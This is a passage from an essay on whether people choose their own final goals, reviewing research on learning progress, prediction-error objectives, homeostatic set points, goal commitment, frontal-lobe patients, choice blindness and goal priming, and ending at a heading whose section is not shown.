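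The students often persisted with one potion until they had solved it, trying the possible recipes in a systematic order. To explain such choices, Molinaro and colleagues gave each potion a score that was a weighted sum of several factors, and used the Boltzmann model, with β set to 1, to turn the scores into probabilities. One factor was performance, a running average of successes. Another was ordinary learning progress. For latent progress they used

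$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{recipes tried}}{\text{possible recipes}}$$

which starts at 1 and falls to 0 as soon as the student finds the recipe. A fifth of the way through a search, *L* is 0.8. They also included a factor for whether a potion shared its structure with others, since one of the long recipes consisted of two short ones in succession.

They then compared five models. The numbers show roughly how much of the sample each model accounted for.

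| Factors in the model | Share |
|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.00 |
| Performance and ordinary learning progress | 0.12 |
| Performance and latent progress | 0.63 |
| Performance and shared structure | 0.04 |
| Performance, latent progress and shared structure | 0.22 |

In the winning model, the weights on performance and *L* were both negative on average. Suppose they are −4 and −3, close to what the students' choices implied, and a student has three potions to choose from. She has tried 20 of the 24 recipes for the first without success, so its performance is 0, its *L* is 0.17 and its score is −0.5. She hasn't tried the second, so its performance is at its starting value of 1/6, its *L* is 1 and its score is −3.67. She has mastered the third, so its performance is 1, its *L* is 0 and its score is −4. The model predicts that she will return to the first potion with a probability of about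 0.93.

A tendency to repeat the previous choice could also produce this persistence, so Molinaro and colleagues added one to every model. The model with latent progress still performed best. It also performed best when they required three successes before counting a recipe as learned.

It is less clear that *progress* attracted the students. *L* measures how much of the search remains, not how fast the student is getting through it. A student who has eliminated 20 of 24 recipes has a 1 in 4 chance of succeeding with the next one, compared with 1 in 24 for an untouched potion. So the winning model would also fit people who wanted a first success and chose the potion most likely to give them one. That is closer to the formula of Lewin and his colleagues than to a taste for improvement. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using a lock on which each failure eliminates many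 combinations but the chance of opening it on the next try stays low.

The task also suits latent progress unusually well, because the recipes never change and the student can count the possibilities. Someone who wants to become a cellist, by contrast, cannot know what fraction of the possible ways of becoming one she has tried. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to the task, and that the students chose goals from a menu, whereas people often invent their own.

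No single strategy fit all the students either. When the researchers sorted them into four groups by behaviour, the largest, with 75 members, learned nearly all the recipes and exploited the shared structure. Another 39 students switched often and learned little. A group of eight kept making the same few potions and succeeded 67% of the time, but this fell to 46% when the test made them attempt the others. With so few people, this pattern may be a quirk of the sample, but it is familiar elsewhere, since plenty of amateur musicians play the same few pieces for years. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* similarly warns that group-level results can obscure what drives individuals' exploration.

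### The attraction of pleasant surprises

Gershman proposes a more general meta-level objective, which he calls a "subjective function" because it depends on features of the agent. An agent that scored goals only by expected reward would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach, even after mastering it. Gershman wants a function that makes an agent lose interest in a goal it has mastered and look for one it can still learn to reach.

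His candidate uses prediction errors, the differences between the reward an agent receives or newly expects and the reward it had expected. Suppose the agent is pursuing a goal *g* and has an estimate V̂ of how valuable each state is for that purpose. If it moves from state *s*<sub>*t*</sub> to state *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, its prediction error is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t)$$

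The error is positive when things go better than the agent expected. Gershman scores a goal by its expected prediction error, *U*, which is the sum of all the errors the agent can expect while pursuing it, with later errors discounted:

$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 + \gamma^2\delta_2 + \dots\right]$$

This simplifies a great deal when we write out the terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
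\delta_0 &= R_g(s_0) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_1) - \hat{V}_g(s_0) \\
\gamma\delta_1 &= \gamma R_g(s_1) + \gamma^2 \hat{V}_g(s_2) - \gamma\hat{V}_g(s_1) \\
\gamma^2\delta_2 &= \gamma^2 R_g(s_2) + \gamma^3 \hat{V}_g(s_3) - \gamma^2\hat{V}_g(s_2)
\end{aligned}$$

Each line adds a discounted estimate that the next line subtracts. If we continue for ever, all the estimates cancel except the one at the start, because discounting shrinks the last one to nothing. The rewards add up to the true value *V*, which leaves

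$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

The derivation assumes that the estimates are bounded and that the agent doesn't revise them while adding up the errors. A goal is then attractive to the extent that it is better than the agent thinks.

An agent that cared only about *U* would be indifferent to anything it understood perfectly, however good that thing was. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture, α*V* + (1 − α)*U*, where α is between 0 and 1. The cello player, for example, might have to choose between working on a suite she could learn but has little confidence about and playing a tune she has mastered.

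| Goal | *V* | V̂ | *U* | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Mixture, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite she could learn | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Tune she has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

She chooses the suite at α = 0.5 and the tune at α = 0.9. The two goals tie at α = 5/6.

An agent that can choose its own rewards might cheat by finding everything wonderful. Gershman argues that this wouldn't work, because the agent would come to expect wonderful things and *U* would drop to zero. The agent might still cheat by keeping its expectations low. The mixture equals *V* − (1 − α)V̂, so for a given *V*, lowering V̂ raises the score. Gershman replies that an agent that slowed its learning to preserve its surprises would end up with less value. This would deter it only if the lost value exceeded the gain from being surprised, which depends on α. He suggests that people may differ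 in α and therefore in how prone they are to deceive themselves.

Some findings in psychology fit this proposal. People quickly get used to good things, and in one gambling experiment, participants' recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were. People also tend to prefer pay that rises over time, even when they would earn less in total. But these findings mostly concern reactions to rewards that someone else provided. They don't show that people choose their goals in order to have such experiences.

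The proposal can also be adjusted, to some extent, to fit whatever happens. When people avoid information, as many at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic tests, Gershman infers that they are too optimistic and expect bad surprises. Pigeons will give up half their food for a light that shows in advance whether food is coming, and he suggests that they are too pessimistic and expect good surprises. He has some independent evidence for both explanations. People at risk of Huntington's do underestimate their risk, and the pigeons' preference appears mainly with long delays, when their estimates should be worse. A stronger test would be to measure people's expectations first and then predict who will want the information.

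Another limitation is that, in the version Gershman works through, reaching a goal is always worth 1, so *V* depends only on how reliably and quickly the agent can reach it. Playing a Bach suite and balancing 40 paper cups get the same score if they are equally difficult and equally surprising. He notes that the framework extends to richer reward functions, but the agent would then need some way to decide how much reward playing Bach should earn. The model therefore explains why people look for challenges better than it explains why they think some challenges are worth more than others.

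### How an agent could estimate *U*

To find *U* by subtracting her estimate V̂ from the true value *V* of learning the suite, the cello player would need to know *V*. But if she knew *V*, she could use it as her estimate, and *U* would be zero. So an agent that has only its estimate needs another way to find *U*.

It could try the goal for a while and add up the errors it experiences. Gershman points out that reinforcement learning already has a method for this, called generalised advantage estimation, which computes

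$$\delta_0 + \gamma\rho\,\delta_1 + (\gamma\rho)^2\delta_2 + \dots$$

where ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the cello player's first three sessions with the suite produce errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.4. With ρ at 1, these sum to 0.41. With ρ at 0.5 they sum to 0.13, and with ρ at 0 only the first counts, so the sum is 0. Setting ρ to 1 gives the right answer on average, but the results can vary widely from one attempt to the next. Lower settings vary less but are biased.

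This only helps once she has begun, because before she has played a cello she has no errors to add up. If she has to try every goal before choosing one, she will never get through them. She could extrapolate from similar goals, for example by reasoning that the piano turned out easier than she had feared. But then she expects to be pleasantly surprised, and it is hard to see why she wouldn't raise her estimate straight away and remove the surprise. Gershman's derivation avoids this by holding V̂ fixed, which is reasonable in a computer program but strange for a person to do deliberately.

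*V* also depends on which policy it assumes. With her present skills she would almost certainly fail to play the suite, and if she knows this, *V*, V̂ and *U* are all close to zero. The 0.8 in the table must therefore be the suite's value after she has worked on it. To score the goal in advance, she must predict how much she will learn. Basing that prediction on recent learning progress takes little effort, which may be the best reason to expect people to use it.

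Gershman says the framework is "not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm". He leaves open which settings would make it work well and whether it can predict the goals people choose in new experiments.

### Whether the fixed objective has only moved up

Each of these models explains how a goal can change by means of something that doesn't.

| Model | What the agent chooses | What stays fixed |
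|---|---|---|
| Level of aspiration | How difficult a task to attempt | The formula, and the values and costs of each outcome |
| Chosen preferences | A worldview | How each worldview judges each activity, and the rule for combining two worldviews |
| Latent progress | A potion | The weights on performance and on the remaining search |
| Expected prediction error | A goal state | The formula for *U*, and α |

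A sceptic about fixed objectives can object that this only moves the problem up a level, because people now decide what to optimise by optimising something else that they didn't decide on. Adding a third level at which the agent chooses α would invite the same objection. Philosophers have a similar regress argument about final goals.

Gershman's function is a fixed criterion, although what it favours depends on what the agent has learned. Two agents in the same place can therefore want different things, and so can one agent on different days. Gershman could reply that this means the function isn't a fixed objective in the usual sense, but the function itself doesn't change. In the same way, a person who always orders a dish she has never tried eats something different every night while following the same rule.

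The complaint doesn't make the models empty, though. A claim that people maximise something should be judged by whether the function is simple, stays the same and predicts new choices. These functions are simple, and they can make different predictions. Suppose two groups of beginners are equally able, but a teacher tells one group that most beginners do well and the other that most do badly. Lewin and his colleagues' formula predicts that the encouraged group will be keener to take up the cello, because they think their chances are better. If *U* guides people and they estimate it from experience, the discouraged group should become keener after a few weeks of lessons, because they keep doing better than they expected.

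There is much less evidence that the functions stay the same. The potion experiment took about 35 minutes, and the monster game consisted of a few hundred quick guesses. A model with constant weights can fit half an hour of choices and still be wrong about a lifetime. In the monster game, a few sentences of instruction apparently changed how people chose. To test for a fixed meta-level objective, researchers would have to estimate people's weights, wait for a major event such as a bereavement, a religious conversion or the birth of a child, and check whether the old weights predicted the new goals.

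If, however, one of these models were a complete and accurate account of how people choose goals, the strong reading, that people choose some goals by no prior criterion, would be false, except perhaps when two goals tied. The moderate reading, that no criterion stays fixed, would also be false if people actually chose goals by computing expected prediction error, because they would be using the same criterion throughout their lives.

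The theory of chosen preferences fits the moderate reading better. The careerist scores the artist's life at 3.8 and the half-converted careerist scores it at 6.32, because each judges it partly by her own outlook. Only the rule for combining outlooks stays the same. If the cello player consults that rule when she decides, it is a fixed criterion. But the rule may only describe how her outlook shifts, without her consulting it, and in that case every criterion she uses can change.

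The weak reading, that innate drives and the present situation don't dictate people's goals, fits all these models fairly well. Even if everyone is born with the same appetite for progress, what satisfies it depends on what a person has already learned and which goals have occurred to her. Two colleagues with the same appetite, in the same situation, could end up with different goals because one had piano lessons as a child. This is less of a choice than the argument's defenders had in mind, because neither colleague has to ask whether her goal is worth pursuing, only whether she is getting better at it. If one of them practises the cello purely to feel herself improve, an innate drive has supplied her final goal. The weak reading is true of her only if she cares about the cello itself once she has chosen it.

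## How a chosen goal gains value and withstands drives and situations

For the cello player to care about the cello itself, her brain has to treat playing as worth having, and it isn't obvious how it could. In the decision process, the modeller supplied the value by writing an 8 next to Playing. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nobody does this outside a game or a laboratory. A program that learns a video game receives its score through a separate channel. A person who bites into an apple receives only a taste, which reaches her through the senses just as the apple's colour does, and her brain must work out how good that taste is. They call this the "reward paradox".

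If brains worked out what is rewarding from bodily needs alone, innate drives would ultimately determine every goal and the weak reading would be false. The weak reading would be much more plausible if adopting a goal could change what a person finds rewarding.

### Needs and set points

The theory that relies on bodily needs is called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed it from the older idea that animals act to keep their internal states in balance. The body has a set point for each need, such as a level of hydration, and an action is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points. Write θ<sub>*i*</sub> for the current level of need *i* and θ<sub>*i*</sub>* for its set point. The distance *D* from the ideal state and the reward *R* for an action are then

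$$D = \left(\sum_i |\theta_i^* - \theta_i|^k\right)^{1/k}, \qquad R = D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}}$$

When *k* is greater than 1, large shortfalls count for more than small ones. Suppose *k* is 2 and a hiker is one unit short of food and three units short of water, so that *D* is √(1 + 9), or 3.16. A unit of food would reduce it to 3, for a reward of only 0.16. Water does better, at least at first:

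| Units of water drunk | Shortfall of food | Shortfall of water | Distance | Reward for the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

The same glass of water becomes less and less valuable and eventually unpleasant, without anyone handing out rewards. The theory also explains why the usual account of reward works so well in laboratories. For a very thirsty monkey that can earn only water, the reward in this model equals the amount of water. Reward stops matching the amount of water as the monkey approaches its set point, but by then the monkey has stopped working and the researcher has ended the experiment.

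Juechems and Summerfield use the same arithmetic but propose that, as people learn, they also acquire set points for things like financial stability, moral worth or professional status. Suppose the cello player is three units short of the money she wants and has no set point for music. A unit of extra pay is worth 1 to her, and a cello lesson is worth nothing. She then decides to become a cellist, which puts her four units short of the playing she wants. Her distance from her two set points is √(9 + 16), or 5. A lesson that brings her one unit closer is now worth 0.76, and a unit of pay is worth 0.53. Lessons have become more rewarding than pay, although neither her body nor the lessons have changed. This is one way a decision could have raised her reward for playing from 2 to 8.

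It doesn't explain why she made the decision. Her distance went up from 3 to 5 when she adopted the goal, so if she picked her set points to keep the distance small, she would want only what she already had. Juechems and Summerfield raise a related problem: in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses goals for their reward, but if reward is progress towards a goal, that explanation is circular. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to simple goals, which then require more complex ones, and that friends and advertising supply others. They admit that they "do not know how goals are computed" and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. Their first suggestion would make the cello a distant means of satisfying some need, which is what defenders of the weak reading want to deny.

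Some evidence suggests that people acquire set points. People will work hard to finish a puzzle when finishing is the only apparent reward. In one study, New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Participants took account of both the imbalance in their zoo and the number of animals on offer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the experimenters had set the payment rule, so balance was a means to money, and the experiment is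 better evidence that people value choices by how far they move them toward a set point than that people create their own set points.

Some rewards also don't fit this calculation. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and people stay at parties after fulfilling their social duties. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour comes from liking alone.

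Someone who thinks needs fix all reward can still accept that animals acquire new rewards by association. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats first learned that a cue came with sugar water. To put the rats off sugar water, the researchers then gave it to them with a chemical that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue. They should have stopped if they wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water, so by Hume's test for a final goal, the cue seems to have become an end in itself.

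So even a rat can have ends that aren't innate, but it acquired this one through hunger and repetition, without choosing it. Rigoli also discusses people who adopt the ends they see others pursue, as the cello player might have done if she admired a musical aunt. Neither process is enough for the weak reading, which requires cases in which someone's own answer to the question of what to pursue affects what she finds rewarding.

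### How a picture becomes a reward

In *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single decision or instruction can make something rewarding without any history of association. In some trials, participants used points to learn which responses were right, as in most such experiments. In others, they used two abstract fractal images they had never seen before, one of which the experimenters had just labelled as the goal. Participants had no earlier reason to care about these images, so if the images worked as rewards, it was because of the label.

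Participants learned from the goal images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in the circuits that use dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from prediction errors. These signals were more reliable in people whose prefrontal cortex had been more active when they took in the goal. McDougle and colleagues conclude that executive function, the abilities people use to hold information in mind and control what they do, may shape how the reward circuits respond.

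The brain results are less clear than that summary suggests. Molinaro and Collins report in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* that the prediction errors for goal images did not reach statistical significance in the dorsomedial striatum, one part of the reward circuitry. Comparisons across the whole brain found no difference between goal images and points, but this doesn't show that none exists. The correlation with prefrontal activity could mean that this activity caused the stronger signals, or that people who were paying attention had more of both.

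Molinaro and Collins repeated the behavioural part with a simpler task. Participants saw one of six pictures, say of vegetables, and had to find out which of three keys was correct for it. In one experiment the goal image changed on every trial, and in another it stayed the same throughout. These are the average proportions of correct answers, where guessing would give 33%:

| | Participants | Learning from points | Learning from goal images |
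|---|---|---|---|
| New goal image on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Same goal image throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |

Forgetting which image was the goal doesn't seem to explain the gap. As a check, the researchers asked participants to "collect" each goal image by pressing another key. Participants rarely made mistakes, and those who made more mistakes with goal images than with points didn't tend to have a larger gap in learning. So people usually knew they had succeeded but learned less from it than from points.

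*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) proposes that keeping a goal in mind takes up working memory that people would otherwise use for learning. After some experience, a person can replace the goal with a simple rule for recognising success (a "compressed reward function"), store that rule in long-term memory and apply it without effort.

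Their first experiment had between one and four pairs of goal and non-goal images in each block of trials. Only one pair mattered on any trial, and the screen showed which, but the 54 participants learned less well as the number of pairs increased. This could be because they confused similar images. In the second experiment, every block had eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, and four of them were goals. In some blocks a single feature separated the goals from the rest, such as being filled in. In others no single feature did, as when the goals were a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Participants saw each kind of goal equally often, yet they learned better when a simple rule was available. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 3 to 13 percentage points.

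In another experiment, seeing the same goal images more often did not help when there were too many to hold in mind. In a further experiment, people did worse if an image was the goal on some trials and the non-goal on others. These results count against the idea that instructions can change what is rewarding without any drawback. They fit the proposal about simple rules well, although Molinaro and Collins didn't model how people form the rules. Molinaro and Collins also found that people who recognised goal images faster tended to learn better, but better learning could have caused the faster recognition.

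If the proposal extends to real life, some goals should be easier to pursue than others for reasons unrelated to their worth. "No wrong notes" gives the cello player a simple rule for recognising success, but "play expressively" doesn't. She may therefore learn accuracy faster and come to pursue it instead of music. Molinaro and Collins connect their results with a similar idea from philosophy, "value capture", in which people drift towards simple measures of what they originally valued. However, Molinaro and Collins haven't tested goals that people set for themselves, and all their participants were undergraduates.

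Rigoli notes in a footnote that people whom an experimenter instructs to do a task may not value success in itself. They may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter. This problem applies to all these experiments, and the undergraduates in the experiments with vegetables also received course credit. So the fractal could have been a sign of progress towards a goal they already had, much as points are.

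When the goal image stayed the same, participants gradually came to like it better than the non-goal image, which hints that it may have become an end in itself. To test this, researchers could borrow the method that Parkinson and colleagues used with rats. They could tell participants that the study is over and the images no longer mean anything, then see whether they still press a key to look at the old goal image. Most people would probably stop. The experiments therefore show that a person's goals affect what her brain treats as success, but not that she has acquired a new final goal.

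Goals can also reverse the usual effect of reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick sometimes the best of several options and sometimes the worst. In earlier studies people had always looked for the best, so the most rewarding option was also the one that fitted their goal. When the researchers separated the two, fit with the goal explained choices and brain activity better than reward did. They also found separate signals of expected reward, so people still valued the options by reward while pursuing a different goal, much as a dieter who picks the salad may still find the cake attractive.

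### Sticking to a goal

If people dropped a goal whenever something better turned up, their present situation would determine what they did. In the Rubicon model, committing to a goal changes how people think. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that commitment also changes what they value, because once they have engaged a goal, progress towards it becomes the main influence on how they value things.

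Eleanor Holton and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of commitment in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. In a fishing game, players filled a net with one type of seafood and lost their progress if they switched to another. Switching was sometimes best because the other catches had improved, but players tended to persist too long. While pursuing a goal, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but stayed sensitive to changes in the goal itself. Among 30 people in a brain scanner, those with more goal-related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more committed and paid more attention to things connected with their goal. Holton and colleagues also tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Damage to this area made patients less committed, so they did better at the game.

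The evidence from the patients matters most, because the scans alone can't show that the area helps cause commitment. The result also suggests that people resist their situation partly by ignoring it. Persistence is therefore rather weak evidence that people choose what they optimise, since a player who ignores the crabs because she is filling her net with octopus isn't asking whether octopus is worth catching.

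*Momentum and persistence toward long-term goals* (2025) explains similar behaviour by a quantity like momentum in physics. This momentum builds up as people receive rewards on the way to a goal, and it keeps them committed when the environment changes. It too made participants do worse than they could have. But persistence may be an unusual disadvantage in a laboratory game where players can compare their options at a glance. Gershman suggests that it can be an asset when many goals compete for attention, when thinking takes a lot of effort or when rewards are rare. All three conditions apply to someone learning the cello. If she reconsidered her decision after each bad lesson, she would probably never get through the years when playing is worth only 1.

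Past rewards can also lead people to select a goal without thinking about it afresh. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris (2015) tested for this in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*. In simplified form, actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, but occasionally an action led to a green state instead. Suppose a participant chooses 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands on green by chance and wins points there. She then chooses between 3 and 4. Careful planning would give her no reason to favour 3, because a win on green is not evidence about blue. Simply repeating rewarded actions wouldn't either, because the action she took was 1. Yet participants tended to favour 3, as if the win had strengthened the goal of reaching blue.

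Participants therefore used habit to pick the goal and planning to reach it. This result counts partly for the weak reading and partly against it. The options in front of them gave no reason to prefer blue, and nobody has an innate drive to reach it, so the goal came from neither source. But it didn't come from reflection either. A person could acquire many of her goals this way and sincerely believe that she had chosen them.

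Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined nearly ten million marathon finishing times. Far more runners finished just under round numbers, such as four hours, and fewer just over, than a smooth distribution would predict. Some of this came from runners planning their race around a target. But runners close to a round number also put in more effort near the end, when they presumably felt an urge to slow down. Qualifying times for other races, official pacesetters and the influence of other runners could not explain the pattern.

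A bodily need probably couldn't favour 3:59 over 4:01. The set-point theory handles this preference fairly well if we add a set point of four hours, but it needs some adjustment because overshooting is as bad as falling short for food and water, whereas hardly any runner would be sorry to finish in 3:55. Another objection is that runners want to impress their friends, which may be an innate desire, and "under four hours" sounds good. That might explain why they care about the time, but it doesn't make the number itself innate, because people who measured time in other units would presumably aim for different round numbers. The data don't show how many runners thought about whether four hours was worth aiming for.

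### Patients who do what the room suggests

A situation can give a person a new end, which she then works to achieve, finding ways round obstacles. It can also have a weaker effect, changing only how hard or how often she acts on an end she already had. If situations gave people new ends all the time, that would threaten the weak reading. Changes in effort or frequency don't threaten it, because a person can choose to become a cellist and still practise more on rainy days.

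The French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal damage who used whatever objects he put in front of them in *"Utilization behaviour" and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). A patient given a pair of glasses would put them on, and if given a second pair, would put it on over the first. In *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes* (1986), Lhermitte took two patients into more complicated settings. One was shown into a bedroom with the bed turned down, and he undressed and got into it. Lhermitte called the condition an "environmental dependency syndrome".

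A doctor's implicit invitation can't explain all utilization behaviour. Someone whose doctor silently hands him glasses may reasonably think he is supposed to wear them, and Lhermitte's patients said something of the sort. But in *The origins of utilization behaviour*, Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) describe a patient who also picked up and used objects that nobody had mentioned, which were lying nearby while he was doing other tests.

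The situation does seem to supply these patients' actions, but it is less certain that it supplies their goals. The man with two pairs of glasses on his nose wasn't trying to see better, and he might not have looked for the glasses if someone had moved them. By the test with the rat and the water, his behaviour could be closer to a habit that an object sets off. Going to bed involves a longer and more organised sequence of actions, which looks more like pursuing a goal. In either case, the patients suggest that healthy people normally have something that stops objects from triggering their usual uses.

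John Duncan and colleagues (1996) described a different failure, which they called "goal neglect", in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*. Participants watched pairs of letters and numbers appear on a screen and read out the letters on one side. Towards the end of a trial, a plus or minus sign showed which side to read from then on. Some participants ignored the sign, yet could explain afterwards what it had meant. Goal neglect was common in patients with frontal damage and also occurred in healthy people, mainly those who scored low on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

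So a person can understand and accept a goal but still not act on it. This fits the finding that working memory limits how well people learn from goal images. But goal neglect doesn't show that the situation supplies a new goal, because participants were continuing a task they had been given a moment earlier. It mostly shows why the third premise is that people's answers can change what they do, not that they always will. For example, a person with poor executive function might sincerely decide to leave her job but keep going to work.

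### Defending a choice one never made

The second premise, that people can ask which ends are worth pursuing, looks less impressive if people don't know their own answers. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers then used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had *not* chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they usually gave reasons, sometimes mentioning features that only the wrong face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

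People have little at stake when they compare strangers' faces, and it would be much more surprising if the cello player forgot that she had chosen the cello. But the effect also occurs with more serious judgements. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed the meaning of moral statements that people had just rated on a questionnaire. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

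Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such changes last, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They reversed some of people's answers to political questions and asked for their views again a week later. The participants' views had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further among those asked to give arguments for the false answers. Participants had noticed and corrected about half of the altered answers.

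This result is a bigger problem than the experiment with faces for the argument that people choose what they optimise. People are supposed to settle on their own ends by giving reasons, but here giving reasons helped to entrench an answer that came from someone else. Even so, attitudes to a tax aren't goals, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone campaigned for the policy they had been tricked into supporting. The participants also came up with the arguments themselves. They presumably found something they thought was true on the other side, which is easier on a question they had never thought about much. The trick would probably fail with most lifelong activists.

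### Goal priming

Some psychologists claim that situations can even set a person's goals without her noticing. In a goal-priming experiment reported in *The Automated Will* (2001), John Bargh and colleagues gave participants a word-search puzzle. Some participants' puzzles contained words like "win" and "succeed", and these people found more words in later puzzles than the others did. The researchers concluded that the words had activated a goal to do well, which then guided behaviour outside awareness. If people normally acquire goals this way, even a long-term goal such as a career in music could come from a chance cue such as a poster.

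Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support a modest effect. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Evan Weingarten and colleagues, 2016) covered 133 studies in which people were primed with words connected with a goal or an action. Primed and unprimed people differed by about 0.35 standard deviations on average. This means that a randomly chosen primed person will do more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen unprimed person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if priming did nothing. The effect was larger when people already valued the goal. *Priming behavior* (Wenhao Dai and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 351 studies and found an average difference of 0.37 standard deviations. Both research teams concluded that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain the effect.

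Direct attempts to repeat the experiments have gone much worse. Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) repeated two of Bargh's studies in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* and found no effect in either. Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications from across social priming, a field that includes goal priming. Only 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 had at least one of the original researchers on the team, and none of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded.

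The two kinds of evidence are hard to reconcile. The original researchers may know better how to run their experiments, and a goal that matters to students in one place may not matter to students elsewhere. But these differences seem unlikely to explain all 52 failures. A meta-analysis inherits the faults of the studies in it, and statistical corrections can miss some of them, such as when researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. The replications seem the better guide, because many had their methods fixed in advance. Some priming effects may still be real, particularly where people already care about the goal.

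Even taken at face value, the meta-analyses wouldn't help the sceptic much. A student who finds a few more words after reading "succeed" probably wanted to do well already. The finding that primes work better on goals people already value also suggests that the words only make an existing goal more active for a while. No priming study has shown that a few words can make someone adopt a goal she had no interest in and pursue it for years.

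### How much situations decide

Experimenters' own instructions are the clearest case of a situation setting a goal among healthy people, though experimenters hardly ever discuss them. A single sentence can make a fractal worth pursuing, or make people look for the worst option instead of the best. No prime has nearly as strong an effect. But participants know about the instruction, have agreed to take part and can leave. They probably follow it because of something they already want, so the situation sets an instrumental goal and their older ends explain why they accept it.

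The weak reading holds up well against the evidence about situations. The frontal patients show roughly how people would behave if their present surroundings determined what they did, and they are striking because other people don't behave that way. Players who persist with a poor catch make the opposite mistake and respond too little to what is in front of them. Choice blindness is the most serious difficulty because it shows that people can mistake someone else's answer for their own, but so far the evidence for it involves preferences and attitudes more than goals that people have lived with.

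The case against innate drives is weaker. An exhausted person can keep running to beat a round number, which anyone is very unlikely to be born caring about. But the wish to beat it could come from an innate desire for approval or competence, just as practising the cello could come from the appetite for learning progress. None of these experiments removed such a desire and checked whether the goal remained.

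These experiments also provide little evidence about reflection. A goal can withstand drives and situations because a person thought it worthwhile, because it came from habit, or because she has stopped looking at the alternatives. Only the experiment on political attitudes varied whether people gave reasons, and those reasons were for views they had never held.

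## Whether a final goal can be changed for a reason

Suppose the cello player did think before she resigned, and gave up money and status as final goals because she concluded that music was more worth pursuing. She needed some standard to judge that. If she judged by money and status, she could hardly have chosen music. If she used another standard, we can ask where she got it.

### The regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson asks a similar question about character in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994). Strawson argues that people act as they do because of how they are, so a person is ultimately responsible for her actions only if she is responsible for how she is. For that, she would have to have chosen her character for reasons. But she would have needed values and preferences to make that choice, and she would be responsible for those only if she had chosen them too. She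 can't have made an endless series of such choices, so Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

The same reasoning applies to goals:

1. If a person chooses a goal for a reason, she applies some criterion.
2. Either she chose that criterion for a reason or she didn't.
3. If she did, she applied an earlier criterion, and the same question arises about that one.
4. Nobody has made infinitely many choices.
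5. Therefore every goal a person chooses for a reason depends in the end on a criterion that she didn't choose for a reason.

Perhaps the cello player chose music at 35 because she thought beauty mattered more than money. She had come to think so at 20 because she wanted a life she wouldn't regret, and she never decided to want that. Two criteria can support each other, but she must already have one before she can use it to choose the other, so the conclusion still holds.

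This conclusion is consistent with her having had good reasons to choose music and to rank beauty above money. She could also stop caring about regret later, once she has something else to choose by. So the regress doesn't refute the moderate reading, on which no criterion stays fixed, and neither does Frankfurt's point that people always need some criterion. To refute it, a defender of fixed objectives needs a further argument that the original criterion stays in force.

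### The finality argument

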